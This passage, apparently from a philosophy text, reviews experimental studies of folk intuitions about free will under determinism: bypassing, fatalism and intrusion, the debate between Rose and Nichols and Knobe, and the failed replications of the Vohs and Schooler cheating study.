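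Murray and Nahmias (2012), in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions*, gave one group the story of Universes A and B and another group a general version of the story about the universe that keeps beginning again. Participants then rated several statements on a six-point scale. Three were about free will, moral responsibility and blame. Four were about bypassing: that people's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they end up doing, and that people have no control over what they do.

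*The Lesson of Bypassing* (Rose and Nichols, 2013) reports that people who agreed more with the bypassing statements attributed much less free will and responsibility, with a correlation of −0.73. Murray and Nahmias used mediation analysis to look for the reason. The story people had read predicted both their answers about free will and their answers about bypassing, but it no longer helped to predict the free will answers after accounting for the bypassing answers. They concluded that the stories affected judgements about free will largely by affecting judgements about bypassing.

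They also told some participants outright that bypassing does not happen in the world described. These participants attributed more free will and responsibility, as the theory predicts. But for Universe A, the share who gave bypassing answers fell only from 66 to 49 per cent, so about half still affirmed what the story denied.

One weakness of the bypassing score is that it includes the statement about control. Van Inwagen could agree that people in Universe A have no control over what they do while insisting that their decisions cause their actions. Björnsson and Pereboom (2014), in *Free Will Skepticism and Bypassing*, distinguish people who deny free will because they think willing has no effects from people who think it has effects but does not give us enough control. A score that combines the two groups doesn't show how many participants thought decisions were idle.

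### Which judgement comes first

Rose and Nichols accept that people give bypassing answers but think that Murray and Nahmias misinterpret those answers. People don't think that determinism makes volcanoes erupt regardless of what happens underground, as they should if they took it for a general fatalism. In Knobe's experiments, people also tended to think that in a deterministic universe a computer's programs and data affect what it does, and emotions affect facial expressions. So a theory that blames confusion about determinism has to explain why the confusion mainly affects judgments about human action.

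The mediation analysis also leaves the direction of influence open, because it assumes a direction and then checks whether the correlations fit. Wet roads are good evidence of rain, but they don't cause it. When Murray and Nahmias later ran their analysis the other way round, it worked just as well. So there were two possible orders:

- **Bypassing first:** people read about determinism, infer that thoughts have no effect, and therefore deny free will.
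- **Free will first:** people read about determinism, deny free will, and therefore say that thoughts have no effect.

The two orders predict different patterns when some participants answer questions about Universe A and others about Universe B. If bypassing comes first, people who agree equally with the bypassing statements should give similar answers about free will, whichever universe they consider. If free will comes first, people who give the same answers about free will should agree equally with the bypassing statements.

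Rose and Nichols ran this experiment online with 60 people, after excluding six. They expressed each order as a structural equation model, a set of equations that specifies which answers depend directly on which, and measured how well the data fitted it. The data fitted the free-will-first model well (χ² = 0.90, p = 0.34) and departed significantly from the bypassing-first model (χ² = 10.31, p = 0.001). A search program comparing the possible models also put free will first. The result was the same when they used only the free will question and left out responsibility and blame.

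Rose and Nichols suggest that people who deny free will may say decisions have no effect because many people think nobody in a deterministic universe makes decisions at all. They compare this to the claim that random processes have no effect on behaviour, which is true in a deterministic universe only because it has no random processes.

They tested the suggestion with stories about three deterministic universes. In one, John decides to have French fries; in another, he adds 39 and 6 in his head; and in the last, an earthquake knocks over a tree. They recruited 158 people but kept only the 95 who correctly answered two questions about the story. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the relevant factor has no effect, and said whether events of that kind happen in the universe.

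| Event | Statement rated | Average agreement | Said such events don't happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | What people think and want has no effect on their actions | 4.75 | 47% |
| Arithmetic | The numbers people add have no effect on their answers | 3.50 | 12% |
| Falling tree | The earth's shaking has no effect on whether trees fall | 2.00 | 0% |

People who said that nobody makes decisions also agreed more strongly that thoughts and wants have no effect. The data fitted a model in which the first belief leads to the second, but not the reverse.

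A follow-up with 103 people used more closely matched stories. John looks at a menu and says "French fries", while Mark works out what fries and a soda cost and says "$6". People agreed less that John had made a decision (4.07 out of 6) than that Mark had added the prices (4.69), but both averages were on the "agree" side of the scale.

The evidence for "free will first" is suggestive but thin. Sixty people is a small sample for choosing between causal models, and Rose and Nichols concede that they can't exclude models with factors they did not measure. A general feeling that Universe A is bleak, for example, might produce both kinds of answer. The arithmetic statement is also about numbers, while the one about decisions is about thoughts and wants, so their scores may differ partly because of the wording.

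Still, their reading makes the bypassing answers much less puzzling. Pećnjak and Anić likewise deny that anyone deliberates in a deterministic world. People who share this view may agree that "decisions have no effect" because they wouldn't call what Mara did "deciding", not because they believe she would have called even if she had never looked at the thermometer.

### Whether people understand the stories

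Other researchers doubt that the answers reveal a view about determinism at all. In *Intuitions about Free Will and the Failure to Comprehend Determinism*, Nadelhoffer, Murray and Dykhuis (2023) looked for three misunderstandings: bypassing, fatalism and intrusion. (This is Samuel Murray, not the Dylan Murray who worked with Nahmias.) To test for fatalism, they asked, for example, whether John will eat French fries no matter what. Intrusion is their term for letting chance into a world that the story describes as deterministic, for example by agreeing that people's decisions could have been different even if everything leading up to them had been exactly the same.

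They ran two preregistered online studies, one with Universe A and one with the supercomputer. Each participant rated four statements about one of the misunderstandings. The researchers counted only people who had correctly answered a simple question about the story, yet 81 per cent of 585 participants agreed with at least one statement the researchers classed as a mistake. The figure was 70 per cent when they averaged each person's four answers instead of counting any single mistake.

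Judged by average answers, 91 per cent of those asked about bypassing in Universe A accepted it, compared with 43 per cent for the supercomputer story. Both worlds are deterministic, so something other than determinism must explain the gap. A likely explanation is the wording of the Universe A story, which says that John's decision "had to happen". This is easy to interpret as meaning that it was fated. Nichols and Knobe's original result was also much weaker this time, with only 30 per cent saying that people in Universe A could not be morally responsible and 58 per cent saying that they could.

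In *Do People Understand Determinism?*, Murray, Dykhuis and Nadelhoffer then gave each of 556 people one of seven stories from earlier research, with 71 to 88 people per story. The original studies of Universe A and the supercomputer had used groups of about 20. This time, everyone answered questions about all three misunderstandings. Judged by their average scores, 69 per cent accepted bypassing, 82 per cent fatalism and 55 per cent intrusion. About a third accepted all three, although it is hard to see how Jeremy could be certain to rob the bank no matter what and also have a chance of not robbing it. Sixteen people, fewer than 3 per cent, rejected all three.

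Intrusion, or reading chance into a deterministic story, was most strongly associated with judgements about free will. Among people who did not read chance into the story, those who accepted bypassing rated free will 2.69 out of 7 on average, and those who rejected it rated it 4.16. Among people who did, the averages were 5.31 and 5.26, so bypassing made no detectable difference. Some of the apparent compatibilists in earlier surveys may therefore have been imagining a world that was not deterministic.

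The 3 per cent figure overstates the confusion, however, because some of these statements are not clearly mistakes. One bypassing statement was "It's not up to Jeremy whether or not to rob the bank." Anyone who accepts the Consequence Argument will agree with that, and can still think Jeremy's reasoning led to the robbery. Murray and colleagues reply that, in the earlier study, agreement with this statement correlated closely with agreement that "What Jeremy wants and believes has no effect on what he does". But people can give similar answers to two statements that mean different things, and if Rose and Nichols are right, people who think nobody decides anything will accept both.

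Similarly, one intrusion statement was that when Jeremy decided to rob the bank, it was open for him to choose not to. Lewis and Dorr could agree, since neither thinks determinism deprived Jeremy of that ability. Kapitan could agree too, if "open" means open as far as Jeremy could tell. Murray and colleagues say the statement holds the past and the laws fixed, but its wording mentions neither.

The answers about fatalism are better evidence that people infer "idle" from "settled". One statement was that Jeremy would have robbed the bank whatever he tried to do. This is almost the same as saying that his deliberation makes no difference, and determinism does not imply it. Surprisingly, neither of the earlier studies found a significant correlation between fatalism and judgements about free will. People seem able to say both that Jeremy would have robbed the bank whatever he tried and that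 he robbed it freely.

In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Knobe (2025) thinks researchers should stop treating such answers as misreadings. He says that if a survey about abortion found people who said that an aborted fetus goes to hell, we would conclude that some people believe it, rather than rewrite the questions until nobody said so. He takes the results to show that people have an extreme view, on which ordinary human agency could not exist in a deterministic universe. In further studies, people thought that someone in such a universe could crave ice cream and give in, but not that she could crave it and resist.

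Samuel Murray replied that people who contradict themselves probably have no concept of determinism, and so no view of what it implies. Knobe answered that they may have conflicting intuitions, just as philosophers do, but not be puzzled enough to spend decades resolving the conflict. Murray conceded that inconsistent answers alone aren't enough to decide between these explanations.

Neither explanation gives incompatibilists much support from common sense. If Murray is right, people share no view that incompatibilists could appeal to. If Knobe is right, the common view includes the claim that beliefs and values have no effect on action in a deterministic world, a claim van Inwagen and Kane both reject.

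### Cheating after reading about free will

Alexander of Aphrodisias worried that belief in determinism would make people lazy. In 2008 the psychologists Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler seemed to find something similar. Some of their participants read a passage from Francis Crick's book *The Astonishing Hypothesis* that argued against free will, and others read a passage from the book that did not mention it.

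In the experiment Zwaan (2013) describes in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, participants then had to solve 20 mental arithmetic problems, each a string of ten numbers to add and subtract. The experimenters told them that a programming glitch would make the correct answer appear on the screen, and that they could make it disappear by pressing the space bar. Leaving the answer on the screen counted as cheating. People who had read the passage against free will cheated more often and reported a weaker belief in free will.

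The result led to many more studies. Other experimenters reported that weakening people's belief in free will made them more aggressive, less helpful and more conformist, and changed how their brains prepared intentional actions. Vohs and Schooler warned that denying free will might give people "the ultimate excuse to behave as one likes".

Attempts to repeat the cheating experiment have mostly failed. Zwaan and a graduate student, Lysanne Post, tried it online with 152 Americans and found no effect on either belief or cheating. Their participants had an average age of 33, and Zwaan suggested that the difference in population might matter. In 2015 Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla also found no effect on cheating. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) ran four studies in which they threatened people's belief in free will, and the threat changed neither their moral behaviour nor how much they blamed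 or punished others.

These replications may have failed because the passage was hard to understand and the questionnaire about free will was unreliable. Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, therefore tested revised versions of both alongside the original procedure. The new questionnaire was more reliable, but the revisions did not restore the effect. FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an online record of attempts to repeat the 2008 experiment, lists three replications, all classed as failures, though two belong to the same Many Labs project.

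The most thorough assessment is *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022), a meta-analysis that Schooler co-wrote. It combines the results of 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Including unpublished work matters because researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that finds something. The meta-analysis found that messages against free will weaken people's belief in it and strengthen their belief in determinism, but it found no evidence that these changes in belief affect behavior. A writer in Nautilus described the effect of the messages as "small and temporary".

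So the evidence gives little support to the fear that hearing about determinism makes people behave worse. It is less informative about people who have believed in determinism for years, since most of these experiments compared participants who had just read a few paragraphs or statements. The experiments also tried to change belief in free will, not belief in the usefulness of thinking, and someone can reject free will, as Caruso does, and still see a point in thinking. Even if the cheating result had held up, it would not have shown that the participants thought their deliberation was idle, because they might have cheated for another reason, such as thinking that nobody could fairly blame them.
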